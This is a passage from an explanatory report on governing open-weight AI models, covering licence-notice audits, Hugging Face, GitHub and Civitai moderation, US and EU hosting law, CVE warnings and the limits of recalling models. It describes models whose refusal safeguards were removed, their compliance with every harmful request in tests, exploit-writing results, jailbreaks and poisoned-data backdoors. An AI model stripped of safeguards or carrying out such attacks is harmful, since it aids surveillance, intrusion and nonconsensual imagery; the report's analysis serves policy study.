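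In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) also checked whether models and datasets labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD (another permissive licence) included the licence text and copyright notice that these licences require distributors to keep. Only 3.2 per cent of the models and 2.3 per cent of the datasets included both, compared with 74.2 per cent of the applications on GitHub. Of 462 models and datasets from 15 of the most-followed verified organisations on Hugging Face, 7 (1.5 per cent) had both.

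A missing licence file doesn't prove deceit, though the name "permissive washing" suggests it. Hugging Face displays a licence from a label in the model's description, and a developer who fills in "MIT" may think that is enough. Leaving out the file doesn't breach the developer's own licence either, since owners need no permission to distribute their own work. The omission mainly causes trouble for the next person, who has to pass on the missing notice. Jewitt and colleagues say that they measure exposure to legal risk and don't decide whether any particular licence binds anyone.

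They also traced what happened to notices that did exist. Models kept a dataset's notice in 16 of 58 cases (27.59 per cent), and applications kept a model's notice in 121 of 2,104 (5.75 per cent). Imagine 1,000 properly documented datasets, each used to train one model that goes into one application. If applications treat an inherited notice as they treat a model's own, the number of dataset notices that reach the end is

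1,000 × 0.2759 × 0.0575 ≈ 16.

This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that an application is no more likely to keep a notice when the model's developer was careful. The audit's results give a reason to doubt that. Of the 27 applications that used both a documented dataset and a documented model, 12 kept both notices. At the average rate, only one or two would have kept even the model's. The sample is small, but it suggests that careful people tend to build on one another's work, and that some chains keep every notice while most keep none.

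The two 2026 audits cover only models whose developers declare their training data, about 7 per cent of models on Hugging Face. All three studies come from one group and use similar methods, so they confirm one another less strongly than results from separate teams would.

### Credit for Kimi K2.5

A model's developer can sometimes get credit without going to court. On 19 March 2026 Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool, launched its Composer 2 model without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Tech Newsday's *Cursor's Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* (2026) reports that a developer uncovered the connection. The clue was a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5", according to *Cursor's Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained*.

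Cursor confirmed within days that Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's Kimi. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes a Cursor executive's estimate that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model, and Cursor's own training for the rest. A co-founder accepted that the company should have named Kimi from the start.

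K2.5's modified MIT licence, like K2's, required very large products to display the model's name, but nobody established that Cursor had broken it. Moonshot congratulated Cursor and, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, said that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI as part of an "authorized commercial partnership", which may have had its own terms.

Publicity worked here because someone found a visible clue and Cursor had a reputation to protect. By contrast, C is an anonymous hobbyist, and E's business depends on keeping its use of the model secret.

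### Automated licence checking

Companies already use programs such as FOSSology and Black Duck to list their software's components and flag licence conflicts. These programs usually miss models because they rely on the dependency lists in software packages, but developers name models in a line of code or on a description page.

Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype called LicenseRec that covers models. It could suggest a compatible application licence for 86.4 per cent of the conflicts between models and applications in their 2025 audit. That would correct much careless labelling, but an application with the right licence can still spy on people. Changing the application's licence also cannot resolve every conflict. If a model's training data came with a ban on commercial use, for example, the prototype may find no compatible licence, and the developer has to choose another model.

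Any checker also depends on what people have recorded. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that theirs needs an accurate account of how someone made a model, and that the information on Hugging Face is often incomplete. Only 29.6 per cent of models there are listed with the model they started from. The checker's designers must also turn unsettled legal questions into yes-or-no rules, which is how one audit could produce conflict rates of 35.5, 3.2 and 1.1 per cent from three different tables of rules.

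Checking would be most useful to someone like D, who wants to avoid legal trouble. If B and C had both recorded where their versions came from, D could have used a checker to find the ban on secret monitoring before opening for business. D could then have put the ban in its own terms of service, which E would have had to accept to use the service. D would then have had a contract to enforce against E, although A would still have had no contract with E.

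## How model-hosting sites decide what to carry

A developer may have no copyright in its model's weights and no contract with someone who uploads them, but the hosting site can still delete the file. Hugging Face, the largest general-purpose host of models, wrote most of its rules after problems arose.

### How Hugging Face came to have a content policy

Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, describe the case that started the process. In summer 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss researcher with a YouTube channel, fine-tuned an open language model on more than 130 million posts from a 4chan forum notorious for far-right hate. He let the bot post on the forum more than 30,000 times, then uploaded the model to Hugging Face, which had no content policy that covered it. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, first suggested that the model could stay if Kilcher added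 warnings and switched off the demo that let visitors run it with a click. Staff later blocked access completely, and one explained that they had found no licence or access control that would limit the model to research.

Hugging Face published a content policy that August that set rules for comments but only asked for feedback about models. In June 2023 it applied the same restrictions to models as to everything else. *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) made consent a core value, covering both what users see and how the site's content represents people.

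Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) give the company much broader powers than the policy does. It can remove content "at any time, at our sole discretion" and close an account with or without cause or notice. The terms also cap its liability to a user of a free service at $50 in most circumstances.

The content policy sets out how the company intends to use these powers. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, quotes the policy's ban on content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" in *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. According to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, the policy also bans sexual content involving minors, sexual content made without consent, disclosure of other people's private information and infringement of intellectual property. The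 company reserves the right to moderate other material as machine learning develops, but ConductAtlas points out that it gives no criteria for doing so and no promise of notice.

### From a report to a removal

Anyone can report a model on Hugging Face from a menu on the model's page, giving an ethical, legal or other reason. The site's *Moderation* explains that the report opens a public discussion, where the developer can answer and other users can join in. This suits a dispute about a biased dataset much better than a complaint from a woman who has found a tool that makes sexual images of her. In July 2026 US Senator Hassan (2026) asked the company to describe how someone in that position could notify it.

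Hugging Face says that it considers harm case by case and, short of deleting a model, may make it less visible in the trending list and feeds, ask the owner to make it private, or gate it. A "Not For All Audiences" label warns visitors about adult or disturbing material. Gorwa and Veale suspect that some gates amount to "friction theatre", because Hugging Face did not verify the contact details people gave to get access. For Llama 2, Meta ran a stricter gate that used a list of approved email addresses.

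If these measures aren't enough, the company can disable the content or suspend the account. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* reports that an uploader who disagrees can complain to the company's legal department or go to a certified out-of-court dispute body.

Hugging Face has also enforced other people's licences. In 2023 it removed a model that could imitate Xi Jinping singing. Its staff cited the licence of some software behind the model, which prohibited "religious and political activities". No court had ruled that the licence was valid or that the uploader had accepted it. A could likewise report C for leaving out the licence file, and the host could act on the report even if a court would not enforce the licence.

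The same case shows why A might not want to rely on this. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the site still carried similar models of Joe Biden's voice. Gorwa and Veale add that a host that enforces any licence on its site has to interpret terms written by strangers, some of which are very loosely worded. They conclude that use restrictions then become a more expensive and less consistent form of content moderation.

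None of this would reveal E's surveillance. C's page describes an ordinary language model, and E uses it through D's service, so nothing E does appears on Hugging Face.

### GitHub and Civitai

GitHub, the largest site for sharing source code, also stores models. Its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy bans projects that are "designed for, encourage, promote, support, or suggest in any way" the creation of child abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. GitHub applies the rule by looking at a project's configuration, marketing, documentation and links to other sites, and at the help its maintainers give users. Enforcement has been inconsistent. In 2019 GitHub removed copies of a program that made fake nude pictures of women, but Gorwa and Veale found copies there in autumn 2023.

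Civitai specialises in image models and began with almost no moderation. When users asked about its legal responsibilities, staff replied that they had copied their terms from a standard hosting agreement and that "none of us are lawyers". In 2023 the site banned suggestive depictions of real people and promised that a human moderator would review new images from any model labelled as representing a real person. The review depended on uploaders labelling their own models, and anyone making abusive images had a strong incentive not to.

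*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified almost 35,000 downloadable models for imitating particular people, most of them on Civitai. People had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since November 2022. Their subjects ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Civitai tightened its policy in May 2025 and deleted models of real people. Users then uploaded thousands of the deleted models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

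### Immunity in the United States

American law leaves nearly all of these choices to the host. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars anyone from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information somebody else provided. A separate provision protects a service that in good faith removes material it considers objectionable. If one of the people E spied on sued Hugging Face for carrying C's model, or C sued it for taking the model down, Hugging Face would have a strong defence. Gorwa and Veale call this regime a global anomaly because it protects hosts from liability for most types of content in effectively all circumstances.

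The immunity does not cover federal crimes or intellectual property claims, and it protects a service only for information that comes from someone else. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a flat-sharing site lost its immunity for questions it required users to answer, because the site had helped develop the allegedly unlawful content. A host that only stores C's file is in a much safer position than one that also runs a model on its own machines and returns a picture.

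### Copyright notices and the leaked LLaMA weights

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects hosts from copyright damages for what their users upload if they remove material promptly after a proper notice and meet other conditions, such as having a policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers. The uploader can send a counter-notice. Hugging Face's policy then gives the claimant 14 US business days to take legal action. If the claimant doesn't, under the Act the host should restore the file.

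This procedure can make even a doubtful copyright useful. The host doesn't have to decide whether A owns its weights, and it takes a risk if it ignores the notice. C can contest the notice only by giving a name and address and accepting a court's jurisdiction, which an anonymous hobbyist may not want to do. A must believe in good faith that C is infringing, and is liable if it knowingly misrepresents this. However, an honest belief about an unsettled question is not a misrepresentation.

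Meta used this procedure in 2023 when it sent notices over its first LLaMA model, though it later stopped pursuing them. It had released the model only to approved researchers, but within about two weeks somebody put the weights on BitTorrent, a system in which users download files from one another rather than from a central host. To keep a contested file offline, Meta would have had to sue, and a judge could then have ruled on whether Meta owned the weights.

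Hosts can also resist takedown demands. In October 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America demanded that GitHub remove youtube-dl, a program for downloading online videos, arguing that it circumvented copy protection. GitHub complied, but after a public outcry it took legal advice, restored the program and set up a $1 million fund to defend developers against similar demands. Microsoft owns GitHub and could afford this, whereas Civitai reportedly had fewer than ten employees in 2023.

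### European duties of notice and reasons

The European Union's Digital Services Act restricts how a host uses its discretion. Any host that serves people in the Union must provide an electronic way to report illegal content and must decide on reports carefully and objectively. If it removes a file, makes it less visible or suspends an account, it must generally give the uploader a statement of reasons. The statement must cover the facts, the law or term the host relied on, any use of automated tools, and how to challenge the decision. Hosts that make users' files available to the public must also have an internal process for handling complaints, unless they are small companies. Hugging Face's American terms allow it to close an account without notice, but it can't rely on that provision for a European uploader.

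Under European rules, a host becomes liable for illegal content only if it knows about the content and fails to act quickly. Gorwa and Veale explain that this knowledge must be specific. A notice provides it if a diligent business could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal or factual investigation. A notice about a photograph may easily meet that standard, but one about model weights often won't, because the host can't tell from looking at the file what it will produce.

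The Act's heaviest duties apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. GitHub reported 11 to 12 million in 2023, and Gorwa and Veale thought that Hugging Face had far fewer. They argue that audience size is the wrong basis for a threshold for models, since a few developers can affect many people who never visit the site. The Act also has few rules about lawful models that a host merely dislikes. It can require Hugging Face to explain a removal, but doesn't specify which of these models to remove.

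### A model as content and as a tool

Gorwa and Veale say that line is hard to draw because a model can both store existing content and produce new content. The Munich case against OpenAI, for example, involved memorised lyrics, and researchers found that GPT-J, which Kilcher started from, had memorised at least 1 per cent of its training data. If a simple prompt can retrieve an illegal text, Gorwa and Veale think storing the model is much like storing the text in a compressed file. A model can also combine harmless facts from several sources into something none of them contained, such as a profile of a private person. Even a host that had read all the training data might not foresee this.

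A moderator can usually see what is wrong with a photograph, but inspecting a model's weights shows only numbers. Testing the model shows only how it responds to the prompts in the test, and people may use it in ways that its developer never considered.

Gorwa and Veale distinguish three ways a host might judge a model. It can look at the developer's intended use, which often appears in the model's name or description. It can wait for evidence of actual misuse. Or it can estimate what people are likely to do with the model, given its capabilities. Gorwa and Veale compare these approaches to legal rules based on intent, knowledge and strict liability. Judging intent is the easiest, because finding misuse means following what happens on other people's computers, and predicting it takes expertise that a small company may not have.

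### "Designed to" or "capable of"

Hugging Face's ban on content "designed to" gain unauthorised access mainly concerns intent. In 2026 reporters and researchers found several kinds of model and tool on the site that show how well such a rule works.

Transformer's June report, *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, found tools explicitly intended for making fake nude images of American public figures, including sitting members of Congress and a senior judge. This was an easy case for a rule about intent, because the tools' purpose was explicit and Hugging Face's policy already banned sexual content made without consent. Better wording would not have helped, because the company had failed to enforce its existing policy.

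Models with their safeguards removed are harder to judge. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July Hugging Face carried more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had undone their training to refuse dangerous requests. In early October it took down one whose name advertised it for cyberattacks. It left up other models by the same uploader and several that other people had promoted for attacks. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed only that one.

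An uploader can evade a rule about intent by deleting a few words from the title and posting the same weights again. The host would then ban one file and carry an identical one. It has some reason to treat them differently, because a title that promises attacks attracts people who want to carry them out. American copyright law makes a similar distinction. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Supreme Court allowed the sale of video recorders because they had substantial lawful uses, while in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005) it held that a company that promotes its product for infringement can be liable for its users' infringement. But a rule that depends on the title mostly regulates how weights are advertised. GitHub's list of factors is harder to evade, because an uploader who wants to attract attackers can't easily disguise the configuration, the links and the help on offer as well.

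A ban on anything "capable of" an attack would avoid the problem of disguise but would cover far too much. Stokel-Walker cites Anthropic's tests of a recent open-weight model, in which the model wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts. In a separate set of tests, it complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its safeguards. Removing safeguards mainly changes which requests a model complies with, and much of the skill is already in the original. A host that banned the capability would therefore have to remove the original developer's release too, along with most other strong programming models.

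Hugging Face does use something closer to this standard for the gravest material. It tells uploaders to minimise the risk that their content "could be used to generate" child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, in a policy clause that ConductAtlas classes as a rule for Australian users. A broad rule is easier to justify for such material, which almost nobody has a legitimate reason to produce, than for code that breaks into computers, which the people who protect computers also need.

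### The case for carrying models without safeguards

The security researcher who bought an infusion pump to test it would have a good reason to download a model that doesn't refuse. An ordinary model may refuse to write her attack because a criminal could send the same request. Other researchers need models that don't refuse in order to measure how much protection refusals give, or to produce examples of abuse for training a filter. GitHub has long carried collections of working exploits for similar reasons, and professional testers use them to find weak systems before criminals do.

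The developer of one program that removes safeguards told Stokel-Walker that it merely "turns a model into an answering machine". Many refusals are mistakes or reflect a company's caution about its reputation, and a novelist writing about a poisoning may reasonably resent them. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how refusals work inside a model, said he felt "a bit torn" about whether models with their safeguards removed should be on the site.

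Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but he objects to making the altered models available to everyone. This is the better argument for some restriction, because a ready-made download also helps people who lack the skill or patience to alter a model. Checking who users are before they download would let researchers through while slowing others down, but a site that accepts any email address or leaves approval to the uploader does little to slow anyone.

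Reviewing the models need not be expensive. If a moderator spent ten minutes on each one, checking the 6,500 tagged models would take

6,500 × 10 minutes = 65,000 minutes ≈ 1,083 hours,

or about 27 working weeks for one person. At the same pace, reviewing all three million models on the site would take 500,000 hours, or 250 years of full-time work. Hugging Face can reasonably say that it can't inspect everything. This excuse is much weaker for models whose uploaders have already labelled them.

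### Tools that run on the host's own computers

Hugging Face also rents out computers on which users can run small web applications called Spaces. *Unmoderated by Design*, a report by the European non-profit AI Forensics, examined Spaces that edit images. Seven of the nine most popular ones undressed a woman in a photograph when the researchers asked in plain words (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). ChatGPT and Gemini refuse such requests. Only 3 per cent of the tools the researchers audited had any moderation.

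A rule against image editors designed to do this would miss many that can, while a rule against every editor capable of it would remove most of the popular ones. Neither is a good answer. When an application runs on the host's own computers, the host can instead require it to filter requests and pictures, and can stop it if the owner doesn't comply. Users can delete a filter that comes with a downloaded model, but not one that runs on Hugging Face's computers. The usual defence, that a site that stores files is not responsible for what people do with them at home, doesn't fit a site that also supplies the computer.

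Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, writes that France's high commissioner for children soon responded to the report by referring the matter to the European Commission, the French media regulator and Pharos, the French police service for reporting illegal content online.

Filters on Spaces would still miss people who download a model and run it privately. In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) checked 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the EU and found that sexual deepfakes depicted or were associated with 138 women and nine men. Shultz argues that takedown laws act too late because people often make the images with tools on their own machines. One reason to pay attention to hosts is that they can act before people download a model.

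### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face, the company that makes these decisions, for about $12.93 billion. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that about $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to an employee retention scheme. As of 4 December, Nvidia still expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

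In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promised that Hugging Face would stay open to models from every developer and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's chips. He said the site had more than 18 million users and more than three million models. Nvidia has published over 500 of those models, so it would set the rules for its competitors' releases as well as its own. Huang mentions improving safety but makes no promises about what the site will remove or how uploaders can appeal.

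GitHub had a comparable conflict of interest after Microsoft bought it in 2018. In 2021 it removed a researcher's demonstration code for attacking flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software. Hacking groups were already exploiting the flaws, so GitHub had a plausible safety reason, but security researchers objected, partly because Microsoft owned the site. GitHub then consulted its users on a draft policy and adopted a narrower one, aimed at people who use its servers to deliver malware during an attack. Nvidia could face the same suspicion if Hugging Face removed a model built to run well on a competitor's chips, even if the decision were sound.

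Hugging Face's policy has some of the effects of a general law. Programs commonly load a model by its name on the site, so removing a model can break software at companies that have never read the policy. Hugging Face can change its terms by posting a new version, which takes effect ten days later and which users have few ways to challenge under American law. A single dominant host makes things easier for someone seeking a removal, who can send one complaint instead of fifty. But it also means that a mistaken removal, or a failure to act, affects far more people.

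The policy is still weaker than a law, because a developer whose model Hugging Face rejects can publish it elsewhere. Gorwa and Veale describe Shoggoth, a peer-to-peer service built specifically to prevent moderation. Fewer people will find a model there, and a hobbyist like C might not bother, but someone determined to distribute a banned model still can.

The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use the site to hurt competitors, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. If the department found a problem, it could try to block the purchase or seek binding commitments in place of Huang's promises. Those commitments would probably cover access for competing chips and models. Competition law gives the department little reason to decide whether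 a model without safeguards belongs on the site, so Hugging Face and its new owner would still make that choice.

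## Correcting or withdrawing a model after release

Suppose A learns, a month after publishing its model, that the model does something A never intended. A software company in this position can warn users, publish a corrected version (a patch), withdraw the faulty version from the place where people download it, or disable the copies people have already installed.

The discovery of a backdoor in xz Utils, a compression tool included in many versions of Linux, led to the first three responses within days. In March 2024 the engineer Andres Freund noticed that logging in to a computer took half a second too long, and traced the delay to hidden code in the tool's two newest releases. The Linux company Red Hat published a warning, Linux distributors went back to an older version, and GitHub closed the project's page. Nobody could disable the copies already installed, so administrators had to replace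 them.

### How software companies warn, withdraw and disable

Warnings depend on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, which gives each publicly known flaw an identifier, such as CVE-2024-3094 for the xz backdoor, so that people know they are discussing the same flaw. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that the non-profit MITRE manages the programme, CISA oversees it, and more than 530 organisations can issue identifiers. GitHub alone had published over 7,000 identifiers in 2026 by August.

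A hospital that reads a warning about xz still has to find out whether it uses xz. A software bill of materials, which lists a program's components and their versions, lets the hospital search for the faulty releases instead of asking every supplier.

Package registries such as npm and PyPI can pull a malicious version so that nobody installs it by accident. This doesn't affect copies already on people's machines, and removing a package can break other software. In 2016 a programmer removed an eleven-line package called left-pad from npm, and thousands of projects that depended on it stopped working until npm restored it.

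To disable an installed copy, a company needs something on the user's machine that checks whether the copy has permission to run. Developers sign programs with a private key, and a certificate links the key to the developer. If the issuer revokes the certificate, an operating system that checks it can refuse to run the program. In January 2019 Apple revoked a certificate that Facebook had misused to distribute a data-collecting app to the public, and Facebook's internal iPhone apps stopped working too.

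### Malicious code in a model file

These methods suit model weights best when the danger is ordinary malicious code. Many older model files use pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as numbers, so loading a file can run code someone has put in it. Hugging Face scans uploads for suspicious instructions. A newer format, safetensors, holds only the numbers and a description of their layout, so there is no code to run. Nvidia's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that converting a file to a safe format removes this risk, and that any CVE identifier should be assigned to the software that loads the weights.

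Developers can sign models as well. A would calculate a hash of each file and sign the list of hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, so D could check whether a file came from A. C's compressed version would fail the check, because C changed the numbers. C could sign the compressed version, but that would prove only that C released it.

Neither scanning nor signing changes what the model will do. A model whose file has a clean scan and A's valid signature would still compile E's secret files. Revoking A's certificate wouldn't stop it, because the programs that load weights don't check whether a signature is still valid. A could write a program that checks, but users could load the same weights with another one.

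The two main standards for component lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, now also have fields for models and training data, but people have to fill them in. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* finds that developers rarely disclose in any standard way which other models shaped theirs, for example by generating its training data. The paper proposes a "safety card" that would record this ancestry. Without such a record, D can't tell that a warning about A's model also applies to C's file.

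### Warnings about a model's behaviour

People disagree about whether a model's behaviour can count as a vulnerability. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy.

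Nvidia thinks that most model behaviour falls outside this definition. It compares a model to a database behind a badly written website. If an attacker types a database command into a search box and the website passes it on, the database works as designed and the fault lies with the website. Similarly, a model that answers a jailbreak (a prompt written to get past its refusals) is calculating as its developer trained it to, and the application around it should have caught the request. Nvidia wants to reserve identifiers for "discrete, fixable weaknesses", with a possible exception for a backdoor planted by poisoning the training data, because that affects particular weight files that people can track.

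OpenAI (2025) has a similar policy of issuing identifiers for security flaws in software it distributes, but not for jailbreaks or hallucinations, which it asks people to report through other channels.

The programme's own rules are less restrictive than Nvidia's account of them. Under the rules, a product's use of AI can't be the sole basis for deciding whether to issue an identifier, and the recommended practice is to issue one whether or not a fix exists. Whether flaws are "independently fixable" matters mainly for deciding whether to count them separately. A prompt that makes D's service reveal one customer's data to another could therefore qualify for an identifier, though the identifier might be for D's application. Nvidia and OpenAI both publish models, so they also have an interest in keeping models' faults out of a public list.

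Still, a wider definition would not cover E, a paying customer who isn't attacking anything. The model does what E asks. The rules also advise against counting well-known configuration changes by an authorised user as vulnerabilities. By the same reasoning, someone who removes the safeguards from their own copy has not exploited a flaw. A public warning that a model is unusually good at surveillance might help E choose it.

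The system is also designed for products that have versions. In a current pilot, OpenAI and Anthropic can issue identifiers for flaws that their models find in certain software. The CVE Program requires them to identify each product by its repository or download and to describe the affected versions, for instance as a range. C's file is not a numbered version of A's model, so a warning about A's releases 1.0 to 1.2 would not obviously include it.

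Many people who find a fault in a model cannot easily report it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36 per cent had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. *FLARE-AI* (2026) adds that the existing system lacks precedents for many machine-learning cases, and that one flaw often affects models from several companies. A researcher may then have to report the same flaw to each company separately.

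### Why a patched model doesn't replace the old one

If users want the fault corrected, as with a backdoor, A can publish new weights and ask people to switch. Many will be slow to do so, judging by what happens when companies retire hosted models. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied GitHub code changes that replaced models OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had announced they would shut down. After a shutdown, every request to the old model fails, so the company can in effect disable every customer's copy at once. Kim estimates that 82 per cent of the moves came after the shutdown date. When OpenAI gave a year's notice for one of its services, only 13 per cent came after that date.

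Kim could count only projects that eventually switched, and some of the late ones may not have been in active use. But if most customers facing a shutdown missed the deadline, D has even less reason to hurry, because the old weights will keep working for as long as D keeps the file.

A correction also has to travel down the chain. B fine-tuned the faulty weights, so B would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the new ones, C would have to compress the result again, and D would have to install it. In Kim's data, applications that relied only on prompts needed a median of 6 added lines of code to switch models, while those with a fine-tuned model needed 693. B might instead try to add A's correction to B's own weights. If one weight was 0.20 in A's original, 0.17 in the corrected version and 0.26 in B's model, B would calculate

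0.26 + (0.17 − 0.20) = 0.23,

and do the same for every other weight. Researchers have had some success with this kind of arithmetic, but B changed the weights for its own purposes and would have to test whether both changes survive.

A harmful capability is much harder to correct than a backdoor. In 2021 programmers discovered that Log4j, a widely used logging tool, could fetch and run code from an address that an attacker put in a message. Its maintainers turned off that feature, which few users needed. No single weight in B's model makes surveillance possible, and E relies on the same ability to extract information that B's honest customers want. A can train the model to refuse some requests, or try to make it forget a dangerous subject, but can test the result on only a small sample of what people might ask.

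Even a perfect correction would be used only by those who wanted it. When a carmaker recalls cars with faulty brakes, it can write to the registered owners, most of whom want working brakes. A may have B's email address from a gated download, but not C's or D's. Someone who values the harmful capability will prefer the faulty version, and publishing a new file doesn't change or delete existing copies of the old one.

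In April 2024, a group at Microsoft released a language model called WizardLM-2 and withdrew it almost at once because the group had missed a required test for toxic output. People had already downloaded the weights and uploaded them elsewhere, which the model's Apache 2.0 licence allowed.

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

The largest known withdrawal of models began with payment companies. By November 2024 Civitai had about three million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026, *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*). Most of its models were adapters. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, collected data on 221,304 adapters in January 2025 and found that the site had marked 33,804 (15 per cent) as imitating a real person.

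Civitai had already tried a narrower ban. In August 2024 it prohibited paid requests for depictions of real people, but Ghosh and colleagues found that such requests continued. Civitai also had a standard notice telling users to keep depictions of real people free of sexual content. The notice appeared on 86 per cent of the non-explicit requests for deepfakes, but on only 58 per cent of the explicit ones.

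Payment companies began pressuring Civitai in the spring of 2025. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that in April the site banned several kinds of extreme content, stopped people earning money from depictions of real people, and made those depictions harder to find. The changes did not satisfy its card processor. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that from 23 May users could no longer pay by card for memberships or for Buzz, the currency they spend on generating images.

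Civitai then banned all models designed to imitate real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company attributed the decision partly to new AI rules in the United States and Europe. Civitai had faced criticism over these models for years, but acted only when it was losing the ability to take payments.

Civitai gave the original uploaders a short period before it deleted at least 50,000 of their models. Other users had already begun organising to save copies, and the announcement sped up their work. In July 404 Media used Wagner and Cetinic's list of the deleted models to find more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, which did not respond to questions. Most depicted female celebrities, though some could have had legitimate uses, such as two models of Vladimir Putin that a satirist might want.

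On these figures, about one in ten of the deleted models had reappeared on Hugging Face within roughly two months. The true share may be higher, since the count covers only what one reporter found on one site. Wagner and Cetinic conclude that models released this way "cannot be fully recalled", because people also keep them on their own machines and share them privately.

### How many copies there are

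Two studies from September 2026 measured copying on a larger scale. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers language models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed. The researchers searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, found 17,727 candidates, and used GPT-5 to classify them. They counted 3,471 original models without safeguards and 8,164 compressed versions of such models, or about 2.4 per original. Three accounts had made 52 per cent of the compressed versions.

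The average hides a wide spread. One producer's 192 models accounted for about 1,800 of the compressed versions. Without that producer, the average falls to

(8,164 − 1,800) ÷ (3,471 − 192) ≈ 1.9.

Nobody checked a sample of GPT-5's classifications by hand, so the error rate is unknown. The researchers also counted pages on Hugging Face, not distinct sets of weights.

10a Labs concludes that removing an original does little to reduce a model's availability. It found spare copies but did not track what happened after removals. People mostly made these copies so that the models would run on ordinary computers, much as C did. All 8,164 copies were on Hugging Face when 10a Labs counted them, so the site could have deleted them along with the originals.

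Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight sites for image models whose descriptions advertised something that at least one major site prohibits or restricts, and found 23,947. This is a broad category. About three quarters of the models involved sexual content, much of it lawful, and 38 per cent involved other people's characters or similar intellectual property. They used GPT-5 to classify the models, but two experts checked a sample of 500 and agreed with it 90 per cent of the time. They treat the total as a minimum because their keyword search would have missed models with innocent descriptions.

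One of the eight sites is an archive that links to copies stored elsewhere. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of these copies to 942 Hugging Face repositories (folders for models) belonging to 424 accounts. They found that 997 of the archive's 8,318 models (12 per cent) were still available after Civitai had removed them.

Wang and colleagues describe the copying as concentrated in a small group. The group is small compared with the millions of people who use these sites, but 424 accounts is far more than three, and an average of nine files each is not evidence that a handful of people did nearly all the copying. The two studies therefore give different impressions of how much a host could achieve by closing a few accounts.

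### Does removal work?

Removing a model can fail because copies survive. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of a 4chan board where people trade sexual deepfakes, found that almost all the explicit models users shared there came through a single archive. Of those models, 63 per cent had been deleted from their original site at least once but were still available. The researchers conclude that hosts should concentrate on preventing harmful models from being published.

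The 63 per cent and Wang and colleagues' 12 per cent both describe what is in an archive, and an archive of deleted models will naturally contain many deleted models. Neither figure shows what share of all deleted models survived.

Much of the survival also depended on Hugging Face, which hosted the re-uploaded Civitai models, the compressed language models and the 3,820 traced files. Their survival is therefore partly evidence that one host had not removed them, rather than that nobody could. Wang and colleagues suggest that hosts share the hashes of models they remove. Hugging Face could then recognise an exact copy of a file that Civitai had banned, but not a compressed version.

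On an optimistic view, removing a model works even though copies survive, because it makes the model harder to find and use. 404 Media expected Civitai's ban to "significantly hamper" the making of sexual deepfakes, at least for a time. In July 2025 another site, Tensor.Art, restricted pornographic and celebrity models under similar pressure. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that people who made such models were running out of easy places to host them.

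10a Labs' own data give this view some support. The researchers found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used language models without safeguards. New applications became more common in mid-2025, when a popular tool made such models easy to install, rather than later that year, when the supply of models jumped. Developers seem to have used what was convenient, so making a model less convenient could reduce its use.

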